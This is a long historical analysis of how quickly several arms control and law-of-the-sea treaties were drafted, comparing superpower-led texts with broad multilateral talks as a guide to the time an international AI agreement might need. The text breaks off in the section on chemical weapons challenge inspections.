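# How Fast Treaties Are Drafted: Superpower-Led Texts, Broad Negotiations and the Time Available for an AI Agreement

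## The treaties compared and how negotiating time is measured

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement that binds several states, sometimes more than a hundred, to the same rules. Writing one can take anywhere from months to decades. Between 1966 and 1977, governments wrote and signed three arms control treaties in under three years each: the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Arms Control Treaty and the Environmental Modification Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union had largely shaped those texts. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which many states wrote together, took about a decade each.

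The contrast matters for advanced AI because some forecasters expect that within a few years AI will be able to automate most AI research or cause a catastrophe. If they are right, an international agreement on AI would have to be negotiated about as quickly as the three early treaties were.

The five treaties cover very different subjects. According to UNOOSA's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a summary by the UN's outer space office, the Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies, bars national claims to territory there, and limits the Moon to peaceful uses. The Seabed Treaty bans placing the same weapons on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. The Environmental Modification Convention bars its parties from manipulating natural processes as a weapon against one another where the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting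 or severe". The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons and requires states to destroy those they have, overseen by an international inspectorate. The Law of the Sea Convention covers nearly every use of the oceans, from the width of coastal waters and passage through straits to fishing, pollution and mining on the deep seabed.

### From proposal to binding treaty

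A government usually starts by proposing a treaty in a speech, a letter or a request for a place on the UN's agenda. One or more governments, or the chair of the talks, then put forward a draft, a full text in treaty language. Delegations work through it article by article until all of them can accept the wording or too few object to block it.

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, then endorsed four of the five agreed texts by resolution. Such a resolution commends a treaty to governments but does not bind them to it. The Assembly adopted the resolutions on outer space and chemical weapons without a vote. It backed the Seabed Treaty by 104 votes to 2, with two abstentions, and the Environmental Modification Convention by 96 to 8, with 30 abstentions. The Law of the Sea Convention did not need this step because the conference that wrote it also adopted it.

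A depositary, the government or UN official that holds the original and records who has joined, then opens the treaty for signature. Signing commits a state only to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, or when it accedes to it later without having signed (United Nations, 1998). Ratification often depends on a national legislature. The US Senate, for example, consented to the Outer Space Treaty three months after signature. A treaty enters into force, and binds the states that have ratified it, once it has the number of ratifications its text requires.

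### The forums

The Outer Space Treaty came mainly out of the Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The same 28 states sat on both bodies.

The two other fast treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention came from a disarmament body in Geneva that has changed its name several times. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the names: the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament from 1962, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament from 1969, the Committee on Disarmament from 1979 and the Conference on Disarmament from 1984. Under the first two names, the United States and the Soviet Union chaired the body jointly, according to *Conference on Disarmament*, a background page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. A 1978 reform replaced the joint chair with a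 rotating one and raised the membership to 40, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, an account by NACWC, India's chemical weapons authority. By 1989, when Bernauer was writing, the chair passed to a new member every month, and the conference decided by consensus, so it could adopt nothing to which a member formally objected.

The superpowers chaired the seabed and environmental talks. But by March 1980, when the Geneva body set up a working group on chemical weapons, they were just two of the body's 40 members.

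The General Assembly called a special conference to negotiate the Law of the Sea Convention, and 160 states attended. The conference started substantive work without a basic draft, according to Treves's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*. Delegations agreed not to vote until every effort at consensus had failed, and they treated the whole text as a package deal, in which nothing is agreed until every linked issue is agreed. Treves, a judge of the international tribunal that the convention created, calls this procedure necessary and lengthy.

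### Measuring the time

The time a treaty took can be measured in several ways, and much of the disagreement about speed comes from mixing them. Negotiating time runs from the first formal proposal or the opening of talks to signature. Drafting time is narrower, running from the first full draft before a negotiating body to the agreed final text. Signature-to-force time runs from the opening for signature to the day the treaty binds its parties. The preparatory period covers the years of proposals, resolutions and talks before any of these measurements begin.

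| | Outer Space Treaty | Seabed Treaty | Environmental Modification Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Law of the Sea Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal or opening of talks | 7 May 1966 | 18 March 1969 | July 1974 | March 1980 | 3 December 1973 |
| Full draft | 16 June 1966 | 7 October 1969 | August 1975 | 1984 | 1975 |
| Agreed text | 8 December 1966 | by 7 December 1970 | September 1976 | 3 September 1992 | 30 April 1982 |
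| General Assembly endorsement | 19 December 1966 | 7 December 1970 | 10 December 1976 | 30 November 1992 | not needed |
| Opening for signature | 27 January 1967 | 11 February 1971 | 18 May 1977 | 13 January 1993 | 10 December 1982 |
| Entry into force | 10 October 1967 | 18 May 1972 | 5 October 1978 | 29 April 1997 | 16 November 1994 |
| **Negotiating time** | 9 months | 1 year 11 months | 2 years 10 months | 12 years 10 months | 9 years |
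| **Drafting time** | 6 months | about 14 months | about 13 months | about 8 years | about 7 years |
| **Signature-to-force time** | 8½ months | 15 months | 16½ months | 4 years 3 months | 11 years 11 months |

The later dates are the most certain because depositaries and UN offices record them. UNOOSA gives the signature and entry into force of the Outer Space Treaty, and the UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List* does so for the Seabed Treaty. The dates for the Environmental Modification Convention come from the depositary's page, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, and those for the Chemical Weapons Convention come from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The sources disagree only on the Law of the Sea Convention. Treves's introductory note says it entered into force on 14 November 1994, but the UN's procedural history and its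 1998 account both give 16 November, a year after Guyana became the sixtieth state to join. The table uses 16 November.

The earlier dates involve more judgement. The outer space talks are counted from President Lyndon Johnson's statement proposing a treaty. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), written by two NASA lawyers, traces the steps from that statement to the agreed text. The seabed talks are counted from President Richard Nixon's message to the American delegation in Geneva, which Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* reproduces from the State Department's history. The environmental talks have no such opening statement, so the table uses the month in which the two superpowers agreed to hold them, as reported in UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

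The "full draft" row is the least consistent. Its seabed entry is the superpowers' joint draft, although NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that each had already tabled a draft of its own. Starting with the joint draft shortens the measured drafting time, while ending with the Assembly's vote, some time after the Geneva committee had finished, lengthens it. A strict count for the chemical weapons talks would be longer, because it would begin with the draft conventions that governments submitted in the 1970s. The table begins with the American draft of 1984 because, by Bernauer's account, negotiators took from it the structure of their "rolling text", the shared draft that they updated at the end of every session.

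The ranking depends on the starting date. The Environmental Modification Convention was slightly faster than the Seabed Treaty by drafting time, but almost a year slower by negotiating time. The two slow treaties can also switch order. Bernauer dates the mandate for full negotiations on chemical weapons to 1984, about nine years before the treaty was signed. The General Assembly decided in December 1970 to hold a law of the sea conference, twelve years before that treaty was signed.

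Counting the preparatory period changes the comparison most. The United States was proposing international checks on the testing of space objects in early 1957, ten years before states signed the Outer Space Treaty, according to *Outer Space Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists. For the Law of the Sea Convention, the usual starting point is 1 November 1967, fifteen years before signature, when Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the General Assembly for an international regime over the deep seabed. The Law of the Sea Convention took twelve times as long as the Outer Space Treaty when only negotiating time is counted, and one and a half times as long when the preparatory period is included.

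Ten years probably overstates how long the Outer Space Treaty took to negotiate. The 1957 proposal concerned rocket tests and was part of a wider plan for partial disarmament, made before any satellite had reached orbit. A fairer starting point might be September 1960, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the Assembly that states claim no territory on celestial bodies and station no weapons of mass destruction in space. That still gives more than six years. The Assembly adopted two sets of principles in that time, in 1961 and 1963. Dembling and Arons found that the treaty's first three articles largely restate the 1963 principles, so part of the drafting was done by then.

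In *Evolution of Treaties*, a study for the Secure World Foundation, Bennett (2025) argues that this pattern is normal. Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, reviewed ten treaties, and concluded that most arms control instruments are "decades in the making". States work out definitions and verification methods (ways to check that other parties comply), then wait for political conditions in which they can use them. The finding fits the space case well. But Bennett picked the ten treaties partly for how many states had ratified them and how well parties complied, so the study cannot show how often years of preparation fail to produce a treaty.

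Another weakness of elapsed time is that delegations are in session for only part of it. The Legal Subcommittee sat for 29 days on the Outer Space Treaty, from 12 July to 4 August 1966 in Geneva and from 12 to 16 September in New York. The sessions listed in the UN's procedural history of the Law of the Sea Convention total about 645 days, a fifth of the conference's nine years. Measured by session days, the ratio between the two is closer to 22 to 1. This count is a rough guide at best because it omits private talks between sessions, such as those that resolved the last disputes over the Outer Space Treaty.

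The right measure depends on the question. Negotiating time shows how long talks last once governments have decided to hold them. The total time from a first serious proposal also includes the preparatory period. Whether rules can be binding by a certain date depends also on the time between signature and entry into force, which for the Law of the Sea Convention was longer than the negotiation itself.

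### Leadership or easier subjects

The three early treaties were much faster than the other two in both negotiating time and drafting time. The obvious explanation is superpower leadership. A superpower-led treaty here means one whose main terms the United States and the Soviet Union settled between themselves before or during wider talks. All three fast treaties broadly fit this definition, though the two governments worked differently each time. They submitted separate drafts on the same day for outer space, rival drafts and then a joint one for the seabed, and identical drafts for environmental modification. The two slow treaties came out of broad multilateral negotiation, in which many states write the text together and most of them can delay it.

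But the groups also differ in the length of the treaties and in what states had to give up. The Environmental Modification Convention has ten articles and one annex, while the Law of the Sea Convention has 320 articles and nine annexes. Nixon recommended a seabed treaty because it would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", and states that gave up nuclear weapons on the Moon had none there to dismantle. Chemical weapons had been in use since the First World War, and UNODA puts the number of states developing a capability in the 1970s and 1980s at about 25. Banning them meant destroying stockpiles and inspecting factories.

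The superpowers were also involved early in the slow negotiations. They held bilateral talks on chemical weapons from 1976 to 1980. In early 1967, months before Pardo's speech, they proposed an international conference on straits, overflight, fisheries and the width of the territorial sea. Neither initiative produced a quick treaty, so joint superpower interest cannot have been enough by itself. It may still have been necessary, or it may have worked only where the subject was narrow and nobody had much to give up. If superpower leadership determined the pace, the long delays should fall in the years when Washington and Moscow disagreed and end soon after they reached agreement. If the subject matter determined it, the talks should have dragged on over issues that the two had already settled or did not much care about.

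## How the Outer Space, Seabed and Environmental Modification texts were drafted

Of the three fast treaties, the Outer Space Treaty best fits what we would expect if the superpowers led the drafting. Its longest delay came from a dispute between Washington and Moscow, and delegations finished the text soon after the two governments settled it. The Seabed Treaty fits less well, because the two governments had a joint draft in under seven months but then spent another fourteen negotiating it with other states. In the environmental modification talks, these two stages took about the same amount of time.

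| | Outer Space Treaty | Seabed Treaty | Environmental Modification Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly between the superpowers | about 5 months | 6½ months | about 13 months |
| Mainly with other states | about 2 months | 14 months | about 13 months |
| Agreed text to signature | 1½ months | 2 months | 8 months |

These figures are rough because the phases overlapped. Allies and other delegations commented on the superpowers' drafts before there was a joint text, and the superpowers kept talking privately while the committees met. The five months for outer space are the sum of the nine weeks before the UN's Legal Subcommittee convened and the twelve weeks after it adjourned.

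### Two drafts that mostly agreed

Johnson's statement of 7 May 1966 concerned only the Moon and other celestial bodies, which he wanted open to exploration by everyone and free of territorial claims and weapons of mass destruction. Two days later Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, asked the chairman of the outer space committee to call an early meeting of its Legal Subcommittee. On 11 May he took a written twelve-point outline to the Soviet mission, as he recounts in the letter that opens the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966). The Soviet government therefore knew the American terms five weeks before the formal draft appeared.

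Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, answered on 30 May with four principles much like Johnson's, and on 16 June both governments submitted full drafts. The Soviet Union had wanted to wait for the General Assembly in the autumn, but on 17 June its diplomats suggested that the subcommittee meet even earlier than 12 July, the date the Americans had proposed. The two sides settled on 12 July and on Geneva, the Soviet choice.

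This haste was new, as delegates had made no headway at the subcommittee's 1965 session. Meeker and Gaither (1965), in *Report of the United States Delegation to the Legal Sub-Committee*, blamed Soviet unwillingness to reach new agreements with the United States during the Vietnam War. The war continued in 1966, but the prospect of astronauts landing on the Moon had come much closer. A Soviet probe made the first soft landing there early that year, and an American one followed within months. State Department lawyers feared that astronauts might arrive before any agreement barred territorial claims, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy. Delegates in Geneva gave the same reason for hurrying. The detailed accounts of the talks are mostly American, so the Soviet government's motives are less clear.

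Goldberg later recalled that the two delegations were in 80 percent agreement when talks began. The most obvious difference was scope, because the American draft covered only celestial bodies and the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The Soviet Union's allies backed its version, but so did India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico. These delegations argued that several of the proposed articles would be hard to apply if they covered the Moon but not the space around it. The United States accepted the wider scope, which did not interfere with any of its plans. In return, the Soviet delegation agreed to consider two American provisions that its own draft lacked, on reporting space activities and on access to installations on celestial bodies.

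Delegations also chose to write general principles and leave the detailed rules for later. In 1964 and 1965 the subcommittee had worked mainly on two detailed agreements, one on rescuing astronauts and one on liability for damage, and several members wanted to finish those first. The majority preferred to put a short article on each subject into the new treaty. When India asked whether "internationally liable" meant absolutely liable, other delegations replied that negotiators were still settling that question in the separate liability talks. The General Assembly later asked the committee to continue working on both agreements.

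The work then went quickly, and a working group accepted eight articles between 27 July and 2 August. According to Dembling and Arons, all eight drew heavily on the declaration of principles that the Assembly had adopted in 1963, often using Soviet wording that repeated the declaration almost exactly. The article banning territorial claims took a few minutes of debate.

### Four months on five articles

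When the Geneva sitting ended on 4 August, delegations still disagreed about five subjects: military equipment on the Moon, reports on space activities, visits to other countries' installations, the status of international organisations, and ground stations for tracking spacecraft. The 1963 declaration had mostly left these open or treated them too loosely for a binding treaty.

Most of the compromises were simple. Both sides wanted to ban military bases and weapons tests on the Moon, but the Soviet delegation also wanted to ban military "installations" and all military equipment. The Americans objected that the rockets carrying astronauts had come out of military research. The final text bans the installations but allows military equipment for peaceful use. The United States wanted reporting to be mandatory, while the Soviet Union wanted it to be voluntary. They settled on a duty to report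 "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", a phrase from the Antarctic Treaty.

The American draft had also required every installation on a celestial body to be open to visitors "at all times". The Soviet delegation wanted visits to depend on reciprocity and on an agreed date. Some of America's usual supporters, including Japan and Italy, worried that a badly timed visit could endanger a crew. On 12 September, when the subcommittee reconvened in New York, the United States dropped "at all times" and added a requirement of reasonable advance notice. Delegations quickly accepted this wording in substance.

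A dispute over tracking stations nearly prevented agreement on the Outer Space Treaty. A space programme needs ground stations around the world to follow its spacecraft, and the United States had secured sites in several countries. The Soviet draft promised "equal conditions" to states exploring space. The Soviet delegation said this meant that a country that let one state build a tracking station would have to offer the same opportunity to any other state that asked. Few delegations expected the Soviet Union to insist on this until it submitted a paper making the demand explicit, near the end of the Geneva sitting.

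In reply, the United States focused on the countries that would host the stations. Under the Soviet proposal, a state that had helped one space power would owe the same help to all the others, including any that emerged later. A state that did not share its tracking stations would have no such obligation, but could still demand access to sites elsewhere. Twelve other delegations also opposed the proposal, including Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had tracking agreements with the United States.

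The Soviet delegation then refused to adopt any more articles formally until the tracking question was settled. That held up the articles on reporting and visits, on which the two sides had nearly agreed, and the New York sitting ended on 16 September with the treaty incomplete. State Department officials suspected that Moscow was stalling until political conditions suited it better. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, wanted to finish quickly because he thought an early treaty would show that the superpowers could cooperate despite Vietnam, and would keep complicated subjects such as communications satellites out of the text.

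On 22 September Rusk told Soviet diplomats that the United States would gladly open its own territory to Soviet tracking stations but could not commit other countries. He warned that if Moscow held out for full equality, the two superpowers might be the only states to sign. Goldberg offered a clause under which parties would merely "consider" requests, and Gromyko asked the Americans to show more imagination.

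Less than two weeks later, on 4 October, Soviet representatives accepted two American compromises and offered new wording on tracking, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for President Johnson* (1966). Goldberg was surprised, having feared after speaking to Gromyko the day before that Moscow would tie the treaty to other matters. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Rostow passed on Goldberg's view that the proposals went "a long way to meet our requirements".

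*The Province of All Mankind* describes the outcome as a trade in which the Soviet Union gave up equal access to tracking stations and got its conditions on visits to lunar installations. The dates suggest that the trade was lopsided, because the United States had put those conditions into its own text on 12 September, three weeks before the Soviet side gave way on tracking stations. The Soviet government had also seen that its position was unpopular, and that an equal-access rule might entitle the Americans to build stations on Soviet soil. The final article requires a party to consider requests "on a basis of equality", and nobody challenged Goldberg's statement that a station would still need the host's agreement.

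According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Goldberg reported on 30 November that the subcommittee was still working on legal questions, including the rescue of astronauts and the definition of outer space. Johnson announced the agreed text on 8 December.

The two governments negotiated this last phase mostly between themselves, but they were negotiating about other countries' territory, and Rusk's best argument was that those countries would refuse to sign. The two governments could not agree on whatever suited them, even in the most superpower-led phase of the fastest treaty.

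### What the other states changed

The other 26 members of the subcommittee got some of what they asked for. The preamble to the Soviet draft called for exploration to benefit all countries regardless of their economic or scientific development. A preamble states aims but creates no duties, so Brazil, India and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) pressed to move the phrase into the treaty's binding articles. It is now in Article I.

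Article I gave the developing countries a binding sentence, but as the United States read it, that sentence required very little. When US senators asked whether the article would oblige the United States to share its communications satellites, Goldberg replied that it set out general goals and that any sharing would need a separate agreement. The Senate's foreign relations committee then put on record that the article did not limit the American right to decide how to share the benefits of space.

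Britain, France, Belgium, Sweden and Australia objected that the Soviet draft made international organisations responsible for complying with the treaty without letting them join it. These countries did much of their space work jointly, through bodies such as the European Space Research Organisation. Britain proposed that an organisation could accept the treaty's duties by filing a declaration. The Soviet delegation rejected this, saying it would give organisations the same status as states. The compromise, Article XIII, applies the treaty to states that act through an organisation and leaves states to work out practical questions with the organisation or its members.

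Smaller states had the most success where the superpowers disagreed or had no strong view, and little where a change would have affected military programmes or Soviet secrecy. The United Arab Republic supplied the sentence that asks the UN Secretary-General to pass on reports about space activities "immediately and effectively". Japan wanted governments to notify the Secretary-General before any potentially harmful experiment, but the Soviet delegation would not give him that role. India wanted the ban on weapons in space to include conventional ones, and called leaving them out "disastrous". The United Arab Republic also proposed, unsuccessfully, that space powers provide facilities to countries without space programmes.

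### What the space treaty left vague

Some of the gaps were deliberate. The rule that activities must be exclusively peaceful applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. Several delegations objected that this left the space around the Earth open to military use. Both superpowers already had military satellites there, and a ban would have raised questions that belonged to the disarmament talks. Delegations accepted the narrower rule as the most practical way to finish quickly, and the Soviet delegate acknowledged that the peaceful use of outer space would have to be addressed later.

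"Reciprocity" was also vague. It might mean that a state could refuse visits from any country that had refused its inspectors. It might also mean that a state could keep everyone out if it had no interest in inspecting others, and that a country with no base on the Moon had no right to visit one. According to Dembling and Arons, the Soviet delegation never adequately defined the term. The United States accepted it on the understanding that a state could refuse visits only from countries that had already refused its inspectors.

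Verification was weakest in orbit, where the treaty gives no one the right to inspect satellites. Cyrus Vance, a senior US official, conceded to senators that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons into orbit without the United States knowing, but said that so few would pose no significant threat. Two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union successfully launched a missile designed to travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit and then drop on its target. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later argued that such a weapon did not break the treaty because it never completed an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department considered it a clear violation.

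### The years before 1966

Countries had taken years to agree on the principles behind the eight easy articles. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the agreements that solar power satellites would need, traces the treaty to 29 August 1957, when Britain and other Western powers proposed controls on weapons in space. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and was about to launch Sputnik, did not accept the proposal.

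For the next six years, a Soviet demand about American foreign bases blocked agreement. Between 1960 and 1962 the Soviet Union included the peaceful use of space in its disarmament plans, but it would agree to that part only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept short-range and medium-range missiles. Western governments replied that this would upset the military balance. The General Assembly could still agree on general statements, and in 1961 it declared that international law applied in space and that no state could appropriate a celestial body.

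The Soviet Union dropped the link after it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. On 19 September Gromyko told the Assembly that his government wanted to ban nuclear weapons in orbit. On 17 October the Assembly called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The resolution had no provision for verification, but according to FAS, the United States supported it because American officials thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. On 13 December the Assembly adopted its wider declaration of legal principles. The two resolutions, which supplied much of the later treaty, both passed within three months of Gromyko's speech.

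That sequence is good evidence for superpower leadership, but the quick finish also depended on work by other states. Between September 1962 and April 1963, the outer space committee received five drafts of a declaration from four governments. Negotiators already had a text well under way when the Soviet Union changed its position.

The Space Studies Institute estimates that, if serious negotiation began in 1962, an established international body took about five years to produce the Outer Space Treaty, and might have taken longer if the superpowers had not pressed for it. This period appears to end with the treaty's entry into force in October 1967. The time to signature would be a little over four years, including the two that the subcommittee spent mainly on rescue and liability. Craig Eisendrath, who worked on UN affairs at the State Department, wrote in a 1967 article that the treaty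 had been "in progress almost 10 years" (reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2017).

The five-year figure is probably the most useful comparison for a new subject. Nine months was enough to turn agreed principles into a treaty and settle a few new questions, but it is little guide to how long states would need to agree on the principles.

### The seabed: a joint draft and three revisions

The Seabed Treaty had a much shorter preparatory period. In December 1967, after Malta's proposal, the General Assembly created a committee on the peaceful use of the seabed. The military questions went to the disarmament committee in Geneva. The Soviet Union submitted a draft there on 18 March 1969, about fifteen months after the Assembly's decision and on the same day as Nixon's message to the American delegation.

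The Soviet draft would have banned all military activity on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. The American draft of 22 May would have banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but it applied from 3 miles out. According to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, which follows the American government's account, the United States had fixed listening equipment to the ocean floor to detect submarines and regarded it as essential to its defence. The narrower ban would have allowed the United States to keep this equipment.

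The two sides also disagreed about verification. The Soviet Union proposed opening all seabed installations to reciprocal inspection, as in the Outer Space Treaty. The United States answered that this might work on the Moon, where nobody claimed territory, but that coastal states had many claims and activities on the seabed. It also argued that checking for every kind of weapon would be nearly impossible, whereas other states would notice nuclear installations, because these would have to be large and elaborate and a violator would need several to make cheating worthwhile.

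On 7 October 1969, less than five months after the American draft, the superpowers submitted a joint draft that combined the American ban with the Soviet 12-mile limit. The ban also covered launching installations and other structures for the prohibited weapons, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Preventing an arms race on the sea-bed* (1975). The compromise came from private talks between the two governments, as well as from comments by other delegations in Geneva and American consultations with NATO allies.

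The remaining disputes were mainly with other states. Hopmann (1974), in *Bargaining in Arms Control Negotiations*, analysed bargaining in the Geneva committee over four phases of the talks. He found that the nuclear powers settled their differences fairly quickly, but that bargaining between them and the non-nuclear states then took much longer. He expected this division to become more common in arms control. He also found that softer bargaining led to more agreement in several of the phases, but not all. Hopmann deliberately left out events beyond the committee, such as the superpowers' talks on strategic weapons, so his analysis shows who disagreed with whom better than it explains why the work took as long as it did.

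One likely reason is the subject matter. Few countries expected to have anything on the Moon, but many had a coastline. Governments disagreed about how far a state's waters extended, and some claimed 200 miles. Coastal states feared that a treaty with a 12-mile limit might weaken their claims, or that foreign inspectors might interfere with their offshore activities. States without submarines or surveillance ships doubted that they could detect violations, and some wanted the UN to have a larger role in checking compliance.

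The superpowers revised the joint draft three times in response to suggestions from the committee and the UN. The final text lets a state that suspects a violation ask another state for help in checking, or use international procedures within the UN. Verification must not interfere with legitimate activity on the seabed. Under another article, nothing in the treaty affects any party's position on the law of the sea, so governments could sign without giving up their claims. A further article, meant for those who had wanted the wider Soviet ban, commits the parties to keep working on measures against an arms race on the seabed.

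According to Hopmann's references, the second revision dates from 23 April 1970 and the text in the committee's report from 11 September. The Geneva committee therefore took about eleven of the fourteen months between the joint draft and the General Assembly's vote in December. El Salvador and Peru voted against the treaty, and Ecuador and France abstained.

This is weaker evidence for superpower leadership than the total of under two years suggests, because Washington and Moscow took less time to agree with each other than they then spent negotiating with other states. But the other states were amending a finished draft on a fairly narrow question, and they did not reopen the basic bargain between the American ban and the Soviet limit. That may be why they needed only months, rather than the years the law of the sea conference took.

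The treaty does not ban submarine detection systems or other conventional military equipment, and it created no inspectorate. A party that found something suspicious would first consult the state responsible, then cooperate with others to investigate, and finally appeal to the Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. Smaller states had the right to ask for help, but it was useful only if a country with the necessary ships and instruments agreed to provide it.

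### Environmental modification: identical drafts, then understandings

At their Moscow summit in July 1974, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to open talks on how to prevent the military use of techniques that modify the environment. An interagency review in Washington had already considered the options that May. *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* reported that every agency thought some restraint was in the American interest except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who preferred none.

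Soon after the summit, the Soviet Union proposed at the UN a ban on influencing the environment and climate for military purposes or any others incompatible with international security. As with space and the seabed, the Soviet government started from the broader ban. Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, told his colleagues about the proposal, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*. Gerald Ford, who had replaced Nixon by then, approved the American position in October 1974, according to Weather Modification History, an online timeline.

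The superpowers held three rounds of talks in 1974 and 1975, which, according to FAS, produced a common approach and common language. In August 1975 their delegations in Geneva submitted identical drafts, so they had settled their differences before other states had a text to discuss.

The Geneva committee still took another thirteen months to agree on a text, though it did not spend all of that time on the convention. The United States opened its case for the 1976 session on 17 February, about half a year after tabling the draft. On 4 March its delegate, Joseph Martin, explained in more detail which techniques the ban should cover. At the same meeting Romania spoke about how the committee should organise its work, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1662 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1976).

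The committee gave a good deal of attention to procedure that year. Its report records six informal meetings on the organisation of work between 17 February and 22 April. The committee continued the discussion in full meetings, and on 1 July it adopted a decision on procedures such as how to prepare its annual report.

The committee changed the superpowers' draft. According to UNODA, intensive negotiations produced a modified text and understandings on four of its articles. These understandings were agreed interpretations that the committee sent to the General Assembly with the convention. They helped with the most obvious difficulty in the text, deciding when the effects of a technique were "widespread, long-lasting or severe" enough for the ban to apply.

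One understanding gives examples of natural catastrophes and records the committee's view that causing any of them by hostile means would meet that threshold. In a statement held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the United States argued that the convention therefore prohibited such acts absolutely, and that the identical drafts of 1975 had meant the same. On this view, the committee had clarified this part of the ban without extending it.

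States could still disagree about whether a hostile act outside the listed examples meets the threshold, and they would have to judge its effects case by case. Like the Seabed Treaty, the convention has no permanent inspection body.

Other governments were much less satisfied with the Environmental Modification text than they had been with the seabed text. The superpowers took it through the Geneva committee in little more than a year, but more than a quarter of the states that took part in the Assembly's vote opposed it or abstained.

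## How the Chemical Weapons and Law of the Sea conventions were drafted

The main dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union in the chemical weapons talks, over inspections, lasted until August 1987. Governments then took another five years to finish the treaty. At the law of the sea conference, the two superpowers wanted much the same rules for ships and aircraft from the start. The hardest dispute there, over mining the deep seabed, was mostly between industrial and developing countries.

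### Chemical weapons: eight years without a common draft

The Geneva committee took up chemical and biological weapons as one subject in 1968. Britain and the United States wanted to ban biological weapons first, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union agreed. The committee then quickly wrote the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 with almost no provision for verification. Its parties promised to keep negotiating in good faith towards "early agreement" on chemical weapons, but reaching that agreement took another twenty years.

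American and British officials argued that a chemical ban needed much stricter verification than a biological one. Armies had used chemical weapons and might gain from secretly keeping some, whereas biological weapons seemed too unpredictable to be worth hiding. Bernauer doubts that this was the whole reason, because armed forces were also reluctant to give up a weapon they thought useful.

Governments submitted three main drafts of a chemical weapons treaty in the 1970s. The Soviet Union and its allies proposed a treaty in 1972 that relied on consultations and complaints to the Security Council, which most Western countries rejected. Japan suggested in 1974 that states ban some chemicals at once and add others as verification improved. Britain's 1976 draft included inspections but did not clearly define a chemical weapon. The committee discussed the subject only in plenary meetings and informal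 consultations, and produced no common text.

The superpowers tried to settle the issue of chemical weapons themselves. At their 1974 summit, Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to hold talks on environmental modification and to pursue a joint initiative on chemical weapons. The two governments had identical drafts on environmental modification in thirteen months, but they did not start bilateral talks on chemical weapons until 1976, and they ended them in 1980 without a draft.

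In those talks, the two governments did agree that the treaty should ban development, production and stockpiling and require states to destroy the weapons they had, as they set out in joint reports to the Geneva committee in 1979 and 1980. Their agreement ended most of the interest in a partial ban. They also agreed that each country could keep one small plant to make toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, such as research on protection. According to NACWC, their working group discussed several other ideas that ended up in the convention, including controls on precursors, the ingredients from which chemical weapons are made.

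But the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union accepted that one state could ask to inspect a site in another, but only if the second state could refuse. The United States wanted inspections to be compulsory. The talks ended as relations between the two governments worsened, so it is hard to say whether they would have solved the problem with more time.

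### The rolling text

The working group that the Geneva body set up in March 1980 was only meant to define the issues for a future negotiation. It had a list of 18 possible treaty elements in 1981 and 24 in 1982. In 1984 the United States submitted a full draft, and a team sent by the UN Secretary-General found evidence of mustard gas and a nerve agent on the battlefield in the Iran–Iraq War. The Geneva body, by now the Conference on Disarmament, replaced the working group with a committee that could negotiate the whole convention "except for its final drafting". Most delegations later wanted to delete that phrase because they thought it showed a lack of commitment. The United States was still blocking the change in 1989.

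The committee recorded its work in the rolling text, which contained the wording every delegation accepted and, in brackets, the wording still in dispute. Delegations put their reservations in footnotes. Newer proposals usually started as informal papers, moved to an appendix, and entered the main text when they had enough support.

This method preserved agreements well. Progress was slow in 1984 and 1985, but delegations did not have to start again when relations between the superpowers improved. However, a single delegation could keep a pair of brackets in place indefinitely. Brackets and footnotes about herbicides and riot-control agents such as tear gas stayed untouched for years, until the final months of the talks.

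The conference's procedures also slowed the talks. It met for only about six months a year, and in 1989 Britain proposed moving the chemical talks to a year-round schedule. Even decisions about who could attend required consensus, so an Arab member was able to keep Israel out of the committee in 1989, and Iraq got in that year only after Iran dropped its objection.

### Challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover the sites a government has declared, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so elsewhere. Challenge inspection is meant to close this gap by letting one party demand that international inspectors visit a suspicious site in another.

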